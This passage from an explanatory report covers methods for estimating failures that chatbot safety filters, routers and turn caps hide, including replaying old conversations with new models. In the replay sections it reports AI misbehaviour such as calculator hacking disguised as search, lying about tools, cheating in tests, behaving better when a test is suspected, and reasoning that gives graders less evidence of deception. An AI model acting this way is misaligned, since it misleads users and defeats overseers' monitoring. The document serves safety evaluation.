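Since $b$ must lie between 0% and 100%, the true rate lies between 0.09% and 10.09%. The width of this range equals the share of replies the filter blocks, so collecting more filtered conversations doesn't narrow it.

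A developer can narrow the range of possible failure rates with a sensitivity analysis, which involves stating how different the blocked cases might be from the observed ones. If the blocked cases fail $k$ times as often, the true rate is 0.09% + $k$ × 0.01%. For $k$ between 1 and 50, the range is 0.1% to 0.59%. The analysis can also start from an acceptable failure rate. If the developer would accept 0.3%, its decision depends on whether $k$ is below 21, a specific question that staff can investigate.

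The lower limit of 1 is fairly easy to defend, because a filter that works at all should block worse replies than it releases. The upper limit is much harder to defend. In the earlier example with blatant and subtle harm, every blocked draft was harmful, compared with about 0.09% of the delivered replies, so $k$ was about 1,100. An upper limit of 50 would have capped the estimated failure rate at 0.13%, but the true rate was 1%. Because $k$ increases with the filter's accuracy, an upper limit that seems generous may be far too low for a good filter.

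Ranges can make it hard to choose between models. Suppose a second model fails on 0.05% of observed replies behind the same filter, which also blocks 10% of its replies. With $k$ between 1 and 50, its range is 0.05% to 0.295%, which overlaps with the first model's. If $k$ is the same for both models, the second is better at every value of $k$. But $k$ can differ between models, because they can differ in exactly the failures that the filter catches, as in the three-round retraining example.

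Long conversations make the ranges wider. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a method that limits how much a hidden factor can change the odds of each decision. If the factor can act at every step, the bounds grow exponentially with the number of steps and become useless after a handful. For instance, a 1.5-fold change in the odds per turn could compound to about 58-fold over ten turns.

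Frauen and colleagues leave the use of such bounds for preference data to future research. They also suggest applying the bounds to reward functions, by describing every reward function that fits a model's observed behaviour and then bounding the probability of harmful actions under new conditions. This would suit the capped log in the second section, where two reward models fitted every recorded session equally well but scored turn 16 differently.

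### Selection models

A developer who needs a single number can model how cases enter the log. The economist James Heckman's selection model, from the 1970s, has one equation for the outcome and another for whether anyone observes it, and allows hidden factors to affect both. If those factors follow a joint normal distribution, the average score of delivered replies is

$$\mu + c\,\lambda(p), \qquad \lambda(p) = \frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(p))}{p}.$$

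Here $\mu$ is the average over all drafts, $p$ is the share delivered, and $c$ measures how strongly the hidden factors link quality to delivery. The symbols $\phi$ and $\Phi$ stand for the normal density and its cumulative distribution.

Suppose two similar groups of users have filters of different strictness. The lenient filter delivers 95% of drafts, with an average quality score of 7.11, and the strict one delivers 80%, with an average of 7.35. The values of $\lambda$ are 0.11 and 0.35. The difference in scores implies that $c$ is 1, so the average over all drafts, including those nobody saw, is 7.0.

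Estimating the quality of blocked drafts requires something that changes how much the filter blocks without changing the quality of the drafts. With one filter at one setting, nothing varies in this way, and the estimate depends entirely on the assumed bell curve. Even with two settings, the curve is a poor guide to rare, catastrophic drafts. If both settings always block a small group of them, the scores of delivered drafts contain no information about how bad the blocked ones were.

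Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, built a different selection model for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. For each topic, the log contains two numbers, the count of ratings and the count of positive ones. There are three unknowns: the share of good replies, how often users rate good replies and how often they rate bad ones. Very different products can therefore produce the same log, as in this invented example with 1,000 replies:

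| | Product 1 | Product 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Good replies | 600 | 300 |
| Share of good replies rated | 5% | 10% |
| Thumbs-up | 30 | 30 |
| Bad replies | 400 | 700 |
| Share of bad replies rated | 17.5% | 10% |
| Thumbs-down | 70 | 70 |

The researchers tested their model on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored every response. They sorted the prompts into 18 topics and discarded roughly half because they fit none. They counted responses scoring at least 7 out of 10 as good, which was 62% of them. They simulated users who were up to ten times as likely to leave a rating when a response was bad as when it was good.

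Based on the simulated ratings alone, an estimated 26% of replies were good. Weighting by topic raised this to 38%, which was still far too low because users within each topic also rated bad replies more often. The most successful version of the model added priors that users rate about 7% of good replies and are about 2.5 times as likely to rate a bad one. It estimated that 55% of replies were good, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. Four other versions without these priors missed the true share by 22 to 33 percentage points.

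The improvement came from the added beliefs, which the simulation favoured. The simulated users rated good replies between 2% and 12% of the time, averaging exactly 7%. When the researchers removed the users' tendency to rate bad replies more often, the model was off by 12.5 points, while the uncorrected average was off by only 2.5.

An ordinary feedback dashboard shows thumbs-up as a share of all replies, not of good ones, so it doesn't give operators the necessary rates, although Morandi and Viswanathan argue that it does. In the table above, both products would show 3% thumbs-up and 7% thumbs-down. To tell them apart, the company would need someone to grade a sample of unrated replies.

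### Cases on either side of a threshold

Many filters compute a risk score and block whatever exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 0.80, replies that score 0.79 and 0.81 are probably very similar, but users see only the first. Comparing cases just above and just below a threshold is called a regression discontinuity design. If reviewers find that 4% of the released replies just below 0.80 are harmful, about 4% of the blocked replies just above it probably are too.

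The design can also show how blocking affects users. If users whose replies scored just above the threshold return less often the next week than users whose replies scored just below it, the block is a likely cause. This comparison is possible because the log records whether users returned in both groups. The design can't show how users would have rated the blocked replies.

The comparison assumes that risk changes smoothly around the threshold and that nothing else changes there. If the developer also shows a warning or switches models at 0.80, the second assumption fails. Users can also bias the comparison by rewording a blocked prompt until it passes. Suppose 1,000 ordinary prompts score just below the threshold and 4% are malicious. Adding 300 reworded prompts, 20% of them malicious, would raise the rate just below the threshold to 7.7%, and the developer would overestimate the risk just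 above it.

The estimate also applies only near the threshold. A harm rate of 4% at 0.81 implies little about drafts that score 0.99, the ones the company most needs to know about before it removes the filter. A turn cap is even less suited to this method, because there are no sixth turns to compare with the fifth.

### Staggered rollouts as instruments

Companies often introduce a change to some users before others. If the timing is unrelated to how risky the users are, it can serve as an instrumental variable: something that changes whether the intervention applies, but affects the outcome in no other way. With $Z$ for the rollout group, $D$ for what the rollout changes and $Y$ for the outcome, the estimated effect is

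$$\hat\tau = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Z, Y)}{\operatorname{Cov}(Z, D)}.$$

Suppose a company raises its five-turn cap a month early for half of its users. In that half, 30% of sessions go past turn 5 and 2% of all sessions fail. In the other half, no sessions go past turn 5 and 0.8% fail. The failure rate is 1.2 percentage points higher in the early half, but only 30% of its sessions go past turn 5, so continuing past turn 5 raised the risk in those sessions by 1.2/0.3 = 4 percentage points.

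Real rollouts often violate these assumptions. Companies may start with paying customers or with countries where they expect few problems, and they may release a new model at the same time. If the new model reduced the early group's failures by 0.3 points across all sessions, the estimate would fall from 4 points to 3. Users who know they have more turns may write differently from the first message, so the rollout could affect the outcome in a second way. Once everyone has the same cap, there is no variation left to use.

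Most work that applies instruments to language-model training addresses a different problem. In *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, Loghmani (2025) studies companies that train on past content and its results, such as headlines and their click rates. These results are confounded, for instance by the popularity of the topic. The proposed method, DeconfoundLM, estimates how much of each result comes from a recorded confounder, subtracts that amount and trains the reward model on the remainder. One version, DeconfoundLM-IV, uses an instrument to make the estimate.

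Loghmani tested it on simulated results for sports headlines. The aim was to train a model to write positive headlines. Each headline's score was its sentiment, plus a tenth of the team's popularity, plus noise. In one scenario, popularity was unrelated to sentiment. In the other, bad news attracted so much attention that it cancelled out the benefit of a positive headline. The table shows the average sentiment of the headlines each model wrote.

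| Training signal | Popularity unrelated to sentiment | Popularity tied to sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| Observed score, uncorrected | 0.727 | 0.493 |
| Observed score, with popularity in the prompt | 0.802 | 0.494 |
| Observed score, with popularity as a numerical input | 0.822 | 0.521 |
| DeconfoundLM-IV | 0.842 | 0.850 |
| True sentiment, with noise | 0.881 | 0.881 |

Giving the reward model the popularity figures was enough in the easier scenario but barely helped in the harder one. DeconfoundLM-IV did nearly as well as training on the true sentiment in both. However, the simulation recorded popularity for every headline and added its effect to the score, as the method requires. The method also needs an observed result for each headline, so it can correct a misleading score but can't supply the score of a reply that a filter blocked.

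In one of Loghmani's experiments with real data, answers on a question-and-answer site scored higher on Mondays, apparently because more people visited. Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the Monday answers and trained a model with DPO to prefer higher-scoring answers. Preference training amplified this coincidence of timing, and the model used the word "Happy" in 21% of its own answers, compared with 14% for a model that had only learned to imitate the data.

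The second experiment used headline tests from the news site Upworthy, which had shown competing headlines to randomly chosen readers. A model trained on these comparisons scored 0.82 at identifying the better headline in new pairs, where guessing scores 0.5. A model trained on only one headline from each test, as in an ordinary log with no experiment, scored 0.74. It had about a quarter as many headlines to learn from, so confounding may explain only part of the gap. The ordinary log was still clearly useful, but a developer who had only that log would have chosen the wrong training settings, because the settings that best predicted the logged click rates were not the best at identifying the better headline.

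*Aligning as Debiasing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper, uses the idea of an instrument more loosely and treats the reward model itself as the instrument. During reinforcement learning, its method gives more weight to examples where the reward differs most between the original model's output and the current one's. On prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, this reduced the average toxicity score to 0.049, compared with 0.083 for ordinary PPO. The method requires a reward model that has not inherited biases from the training data or the prompts, which would probably rule out one trained on a filtered deployment log.

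*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also proposes instruments to correct reward models that favour long or confident answers. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026), by contrast, experiments and simulation identify the answer, and the logs only make the estimate more precise.

### Before and after a change

When a company raises a cap, its new log contains turns that the old one lacked. *Off-Policy Evaluation of Bandit Algorithm from Dependent Samples under Batch Update Policy* (2020) considers logs of this kind. For example, one period might allow actions 1, 2 and 3, and the next 1, 2 and 4. Pooling the two periods covers all four actions. But if the model also changed between the periods, the same action may have a different outcome.

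Suppose a company raises its cap on conversation length from 5 turns to 20 and updates the model on the same day. The risk per turn in turns 1 to 5 falls from 0.1% to 0.05%, and the new log shows a risk of 1% per turn in turns 16 to 20. If the update halved the risk on every turn, the old model's risk in turns 16 to 20 was 2%, but it could have been far higher if the update mainly fixed long conversations.

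The second possibility is realistic, because the tagging system that Microsoft added while raising Bing's limits dealt with a confusion similar to one the company had reported in long sessions. In that case, the early turns would understate how much the update helped.

A comparison group can remove part of the uncertainty. Suppose business customers received the new model but kept the old cap, and their rate of failed sessions fell from 0.4% to 0.2%, while the rate for other users, who received both the new model and a longer cap, rose from 0.5% to 1.5%. If the update alone would also have lowered the other users' rate by 0.2 points, the longer cap added 1.2 points. This method, called difference-in-differences, depends on the two groups responding alike to the update. The estimate applies only to the new model, because neither group had long sessions with the old model.

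## Can replaying old conversations with a new model reveal the missing failures?

A developer can often generate a reply that is missing from a log by taking a real conversation, deleting the old model's reply and having a new model write another. The new reply is direct evidence about the new model, although the user wrote their messages while using the old product.

OpenAI has tested this replay method on its own releases. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) call it deployment simulation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The method evaluates a model before release and does not train it on preferences. Because no user reacts to the regenerated replies, it yields failure rates but no new data on what users prefer.

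### From an old conversation to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations. For each one, it keeps the conversation up to and including that message and discards the rest.
2. The candidate model writes the next reply, in an environment that imitates the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the developer was not yet tracking.
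4. The developer fixes a grading procedure for each kind of misbehaviour and measures how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, the developer applies the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecast.

Suppose a user has discussed a tax return with GPT-5.2 for three exchanges and then asks about a late-filing penalty. GPT-5.4 answers that question, and the simulation ends there. The user's actual next message can't be used to continue it, because that message responds to GPT-5.2's answer.

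Let $D_Y$ be the distribution of conversation prefixes from the old model $Y$, and $f_c(X, h)$ the probability that the new model $X$ commits failure $c$ after prefix $h$. The forecast and the quantity it tries to predict are

$$r_c(X \to Y) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim D_Y}\, f_c(X, h), \qquad r_c(X) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim D_X}\, f_c(X, h).$$

They are equal if users bring the same conversations to both models and the simulated environment matches the real one.

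The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in the Thinking versions that reason before answering. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers also excluded temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from employees, Enterprise accounts, the API and the coding agent Codex.

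They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as hate or help with self-harm, and nine concern misaligned actions, such as lying about a tool's results. GPT-5 Thinking graded the last reply in each conversation.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

OpenAI already had a test called Challenging Prompts, which consists of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. It covers nine of the 20 categories. Across three releases, the real failure rate in one of these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 cases (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%).

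Three of the six wrong predictions by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where the test recorded no failures for any model and so predicted no change. When smaller changes are included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16. Replay was probably the better predictor, but the size of its advantage is uncertain because the cases are few and come from closely related models.

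Replay also predicts failure rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 6.7. The errors for GPT-5.4 varied widely, as these examples show. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
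|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Overall, replay predicted GPT-5.4's failure rates about as well as assuming they would match GPT-5.2's. Replay gave the better forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It did better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Replay is therefore most useful when a rate is about to change a lot, which a developer cannot know in advance.

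The forecast was least accurate for calculator hacking, where it was about 21 times too low. In this behaviour, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. Yet calculator hacking is also the best evidence that replay can reveal something new. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the audit of simulated replies would have found it before that model's release. Williams and colleagues ran that audit in retrospect, and calculator hacking is the only new misalignment they know of in the traffic they studied, so this case shows little about how often an audit would miss one.

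The GPT-5.4 forecasts were a stricter test than the earlier ones. The researchers registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They later corrected two errors in the baselines, and both corrections made their method look worse.

### Old prefixes and an unfaithful environment

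A forecast can be wrong because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulation differs from the live product. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. The ratio of forecast to reality then splits into two factors:

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}}_{\text{old prefixes}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{environment}}.$$

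The two errors can partly cancel. If the old prefixes doubled the forecast and the environment cut it to a third, the forecast would be two-thirds of the true rate, which is closer than either error alone would leave it.

The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so the environment alone must have made the calculator-hacking forecast at least eight times too low. The researchers suspect the main cause was the software they used to generate replies, which differed from the live system's. They have since fixed it.

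Replaying tool use is a more lasting problem. A web search may return different results a month later, and a file may have changed. A developer also can't let an unreleased model act on live systems, because it could do the damage the test is meant to predict.

For coding agents, OpenAI therefore has a second model imitate the tools. In a test on about 120,000 internal Codex sessions, this model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. A judge that saw a real and a simulated continuation side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitating model had none of these aids, the rate was 11.6%.

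OpenAI has since made the method part of its launches. Many of the company's observations about GPT-5.6's misbehaviour came from this method, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73.

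In that replay, the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of sessions, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. A model that suspects a test may behave better, but when OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model had voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Ordinary chat is easier to imitate. When asked whether conversations were tests, GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1% of simulated ChatGPT conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly all conventional test items.

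The error from using old prefixes was small, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 ran in much the same product, and the two sets of conversations were about six weeks apart. The researchers also applied the same exclusions to both sets. If a kind of conversation is missing from both, it doesn't affect the measured error, however often the new model would fail in it.

### Replaying WildChat

Outside researchers have no access to ChatGPT's logs, so OpenAI also tested the method on WildChat, the public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The researchers took 100,000 conversations and had recent models rewrite the last reply in each. Their estimates differed from the real rates after release by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they started from recent ChatGPT conversations. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in a given category 63.9%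 of the time.

This is a good result for conversations that are two or three years old. Sheahan and Carroll report that GPT-5.1 even showed calculator hacking on WildChat at a rate similar to its rate in real use, although the models in the original conversations did not do this. Replay can therefore reveal a failure that is absent from the log, as long as the log contains requests that provoke it.

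About 67% of the sampled conversations had two user turns or fewer, and 3% consisted of a single greeting, so a log like this can provide only limited evidence about failures that develop over many turns.

The method also did much worse in the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. They put the errors there at about 37 times those in the remaining categories. A few very large errors probably account for most of that figure, because the average error across all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, was only 3.6-fold. Few people in 2023 were asking a chatbot to carry out long tasks with tools, so WildChat has few prefixes in which such failures could occur.

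In a further test, GPT-5.4 Thinking judged the replies of 15 models from four companies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of the models had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked these 11 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll suggest this may be because Petri's overall scores depend mostly on common failures, in which case the match would not show that short, ordinary chats can replace a search for dangerous behaviour.

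Both the WildChat rates and the real rates come from models running with OpenAI's full set of safety measures. Such a replay can therefore accurately predict how the protected product behaves without revealing the harmful drafts that its filters block.

### What replay can and cannot recover

A developer can change this by running the replay with some protections switched off. OpenAI already runs its Challenging Prompts evaluations without system-level safeguards. Williams and colleagues did not use replay to study hidden failures this way, but we can infer from how the method works what it could recover.

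| Measure in the old product | What replay could recover | What would stay missing |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | The model's unfiltered reply to the same message | How the user would have responded to it |
| Safety router | The default model's reply to a rerouted message | The rest of that conversation |
| System-prompt patch | The reply without the patch | Questions that users would have asked without it |
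| Input filter | The reply to a blocked prompt, if the log kept the prompt | Prompts that the company did not store |
| Turn cap | New replies on the turns before the cap | Every later turn |
| Consent and account rules | Nothing | All excluded conversations |

In the router example from the third section, the default model's failure rate on messages from people in distress was 2% in its log, because the router had sent most of those messages to a more careful model. By replaying all the messages from people in distress with the default model, the developer can find its true failure rate, 9.2%.

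A turn cap is a different matter. Under a five-turn cap, the longest prefix in the log has four exchanges and a fifth question. Suppose that without the cap 10% of replies would come after turn 5, and that the new model fails on 3% of those and 0.1% of the earlier ones. The replay forecasts a failure rate of 0.1%. If the company keeps the cap, the check after release also finds 0.1%, and the forecast looks perfect. If it removes the cap, the rate is

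$$0.9 \times 0.1\% + 0.1 \times 3\% = 0.39\%.$$

Even where long prefixes exist, another model wrote the earlier replies. Laban and colleagues found that models tend to guess too early and then rely on their guesses. A candidate that takes over on turn 15 works from the old model's guesses instead of its own. If the old model was careful, or a safety router had replaced its worst replies, the candidate starts from a better position than it would have reached alone. A careless old model may make the candidate look worse than it is.

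Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates. This is some evidence that inherited replies matter little for average rates in ordinary ChatGPT use. It is weaker evidence about long conversations, because a large effect in a small share of traffic could barely change the average. One would expect such an effect in emotional reliance, where the forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of three. The published rates don't show whether long conversations were the reason.

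Rare failures are also hard to find. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the risky prefixes and then weighting the results to correct for this. This would help only if the log contains such prefixes.

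Replay also depends on the grader. To detect misaligned actions, the grader reads the model's private reasoning, which may show that the model knows a claim is false. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information. If this trend continues, forecasts and post-release checks could miss the same deception and still agree.

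Replay works best for failures that show up in a single reply to a request the old product allowed and stored. GPT-4o's flattery was probably this kind of failure, so replaying ordinary conversations might well have exposed it if auditors had checked for it.

### Can simulated users continue the conversation?

A developer can continue a logged conversation past its end by having a second language model play the user. The candidate model answers the last real message, the simulated user replies, and the exchange runs for as many turns as the developer wants. The accuracy of the resulting failure rate depends on how closely the simulated user matches real users, and studies from 2025 and 2026 have found consistent differences between them.

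In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with real ones on the same tasks. They chose 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and LMSYS in which a user spent at least four turns on one task, and wrote a short description of each task. Seven simulators then attempted these tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. Six were general-purpose models instructed to act as users, and the seventh, UserLM, had been trained on real users' messages from WildChat.

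The simulated users were generally easier to deal with than real users. Those based on general-purpose models wrote far more, gave more praise and disclosed more about themselves. Real users wrote 150 words per conversation on average, while GPT-5.2 wrote 2,102 when it had a persona tailored to the task. Liu and colleagues conclude that tests with simulated users could make a chatbot look better than it is.

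UserLM was closer to real behaviour. Its mix of feedback differed from that of real users by 6.7 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 100 (nothing in common), while the other six differed by 25 to 45. It had an advantage because some test conversations came from the dataset it was trained on. It was also unrealistic in when it ended conversations, which matters a great deal if the aim is to learn how long people would continue without a cap.

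The study offers no evidence about very long conversations, since every simulation stopped after turn 10. The researchers also took their WildChat examples from the non-toxic part of the dataset, so hostile users are under-represented, even though safety measures are especially likely to cut their conversations short.

In a larger comparison, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) paid 451 people to play airline and retail customers in 165 tasks, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulators (*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*). They combined measures of communication style, information sharing, clarification, reactions to errors, task success and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

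When the customer-service agent made a mistake, simulated customers tended to quietly change their approach, while people would object. Simulated customers also gave complete information at the start. The agent succeeded more often with them than with people, and the simulated customers rated it too generously. More capable models were not reliably better simulators. UserLM scored only 62.0 here, so its success at imitating chatbot users did not carry over to customer service. The human participants were also acting, so a customer who has really missed a flight might be angrier than they were.

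Simulated users can also stray from their assigned role. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) found in 52 conversations that two small open models had trouble sticking to the user's goal over several turns. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) cites studies in which models trained as assistants flattered the other party and drifted from their persona. It argues for building simulators from base models, which have not had that training.

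*SimulatorArena* (2025) reaches a more positive conclusion, that simulators with detailed user profiles can be an effective, low-cost substitute for people in evaluating assistants. This is compatible with the other results, because a simulator that is equally polite to every assistant may still identify the better one, though it can't measure how often that assistant would fail with an angry user on turn 16.

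For that question, the errors probably lead to underestimates. Because Bing's chatbot tended to reflect the user's tone, a simulated user who stays cheerful and forgives mistakes would seldom have provoked its hostility. Small errors also accumulate. If each simulated message has a 90% chance of being one a real user might have sent, only about 35% of ten-turn continuations would be realistic throughout.

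A developer can instead make simulated users difficult. OpenAI does this in its tests on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, where an adversarial simulated user adapts to the model's replies over a long conversation and the grader checks every reply, not only the last. Such tests can reveal failures that no logged prefix would lead to. But OpenAI warns that their error rates are not representative of average use, so they show that a failure is possible, not how common it would be. To estimate that, a company needs some real conversations that continue past the point where the old product would have stopped them.

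## How can deliberate randomisation and better logging supply the missing cases?

A company can collect such conversations with a lottery like the one in the sixth section, which lifted the turn cap for a small random share of sessions. These experiments have to stay small because they disrupt the product and can expose people to failures. Their value depends on how well the company can combine their results with its large, biased log and with replay.

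### A log, an experiment and a simulator

In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jikai Jin and Vasilis Syrgkanis analyse this combination for choosing between models. They assume that a developer has three sources of data:

- a large log in which users chose their own models
- a small experiment in which a lottery chose the model and someone scored the result
- a simulator that reruns any model on a stored prompt, much like replay

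The log is confounded. For example, a reader who likes short summaries may choose a model known for them and then rate it highly.

Let $x$ be the prompt, $a$ the model and $m$ the text it writes. Let $r^*(x, m)$ be the average score that text $m$ receives in the experiment. The value of model $a$ on prompt $x$ is

$$q(x, a) = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim p_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid x, a)}\big[r^*(x, m)\big].$$

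The simulator predicts what the model would write, and the experiment measures how good those answers are. Suppose a model answers briefly 70% of the time and at length 30% of the time. If brief answers average 0.6 in the experiment and long ones 0.9, the model's value is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69. The estimate from the log is 0.78, because the people who chose this model prefer brevity and rate its brief answers 0.9 and its long ones 0.5.

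The log can reduce the error in estimating $r^*$ from a small experiment, even though it does not appear in the formula. A developer can fit an initial predictor to the log and correct it with the experiment's data, or use the log to learn which features of a text tend to matter.

Jin and Syrgkanis tested several such methods on summaries of 48 news articles. Twenty models had written the summaries, and an AI judge had scored them. Each method recommended a model for each article. Regret is the average gap between the recommended model's score and the best available score, so lower is better.

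| Logged cases | Randomised labels | Experiment only | Best method using the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.0170 | 0.0128 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.0121 | 0.0128 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.0140 | 0.0120 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 0.0118 | 0.0120 |

The log helped when there were only 20 randomised labels and made almost no difference when there were 200. The experiment-only method ignores the log, yet its regret with 20 labels still varied between two sets of runs, from 0.0170 to 0.0140. If chance can produce a gap of 0.003, it could also produce the lead of 0.0007 at 200 labels.

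With 2,000 logged cases, using the log alone also scored 0.0128, so the simulated bias did little harm here. The experiment mattered more when the researchers changed the score to reward only near-perfect summaries. Using the experiment alone then gave an average regret of 0.0376, compared with 0.0423 for a method that pooled it with the log.

In a second benchmark, the methods chose between AI-written fixes for software bugs. Each fix's score depended on whether it worked and on its size and focus. When success had a weight below about 0.25, a method that used the log only to learn features and took its scores from the experiment was among the best. Above that weight, methods that used the logged scores directly did better than it did. The features learned from the log described what a fix looked like, which is a poor guide to whether it works.

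The summaries and fixes were real, but the researchers simulated the users' choices and the lottery by resampling the same data. The theorem also covers only single-turn conversations. It assumes that a user's hidden traits do not affect the text once the prompt and model are fixed, but in a longer conversation those traits influence every message the user sends.

Another assumption is that the experiment includes the kinds of text that the simulator produces. If the experiment runs behind an output filter, nobody scores the blocked drafts, and $r^*$ is undefined for them. To learn about those drafts, a company has to release some of them or have someone grade them.

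### What lenders learned from random approvals

Lenders have tested randomisation because they normally observe repayment only for the applicants they accept. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) used data from Monedo, which made small loans in Spain and approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these loans, 66% went bad, meaning the borrower was behind on payments for at least three months in a row, compared with 39% of 39,579 ordinary accepted loans. Monedo historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If loans to those it would normally have accepted from the random group also went bad 39% of the time, the rate among those it would have rejected was roughly 73% to 84%.

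The random sample contained about 530 more bad loans than an equal number of ordinary loans would have, but it let the researchers check how well different methods predict a credit model's performance on all applicants. The table shows the methods' typical error in predicting two measures. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a bad loan as riskier than a good one, and the bad-loan rate is the share of bad loans among the applicants the model would accept.

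| Method | Error in AUC | Error in bad-loan rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring rejected applicants | 0.123 | 0.036 |
| Reweighting | 0.128 | 0.032 |
| Doubly robust | not applicable | 0.117 |
| Assumed outcomes for rejected applicants | 0.011 | 0.013 |

Reweighting did about as well as ignoring the problem, and the doubly robust method did much worse. Both needed outcomes for rejected applicants, which the ordinary data did not contain. The best method filled in those outcomes using a prior estimate of each applicant's risk. Without the random sample, the researchers could not have confirmed that these estimates were good enough.

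Correcting the training data helped less. The best of nine methods raised the credit model's AUC from 0.798 to 0.817. For a chatbot company, this suggests that a small random sample may be more useful for measuring a model than for training it.

*Inclusive FinTech Lending via Contrastive Learning and Domain Adaptation* (2023) describes a broader experiment, in which another lending platform approved every application without screening for three weeks. A chatbot company could not responsibly switch off all its filters for that long, so it needs experiments that expose fewer people to harm.

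### Comparing the designs

| Design | What it reveals | Who bears the risk | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random holdout | Failures and reactions without the safeguard | Users in the holdout and people they might harm | Cases excluded from the lottery |
| Silent filter | What a new filter would flag | Nobody beyond the existing risk | Reactions to being blocked |
| Review of blocked drafts | Whether the drafts were harmful | Reviewers, and users whose text they read | Users' reactions and later turns |
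| Consenting testers | Long or unfiltered conversations | Volunteers | How other people behave |
| Gradually raised cap | The next few turns | Users in the longer sessions | Turns beyond the new cap |

**Random holdouts.** The payments company Stripe uses a holdout to evaluate its fraud filter. Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* gives an example in which the filter would block 100,000 payments with risk scores above 50, but lets a random 5% through. If 4,000 of those 5,000 payments turn out to be fraudulent, Stripe can estimate that 80,000 of the 100,000 were. Stripe tells its customers that without such a holdout they have "no way of knowing" which blocked payments would have proved fraudulent.

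The same data can train the next filter, with each released payment counted 20 times. Manapat warns that if a company trains only on payments the old filter allowed, the new filter will be biased towards the fraud the old one missed. The delivered record in the third section is similar, in that most of the remaining failures were subtle.

Stripe improved on the flat 5% release rate by releasing more payments near the threshold and almost none at the top of the scale, perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000. This gives the most information where the filter is least certain. But weighting each released payment by up to 10,000 makes the estimates for the highest scores very uncertain. A chatbot company can have reviewers read its highest-scoring drafts instead of releasing them.

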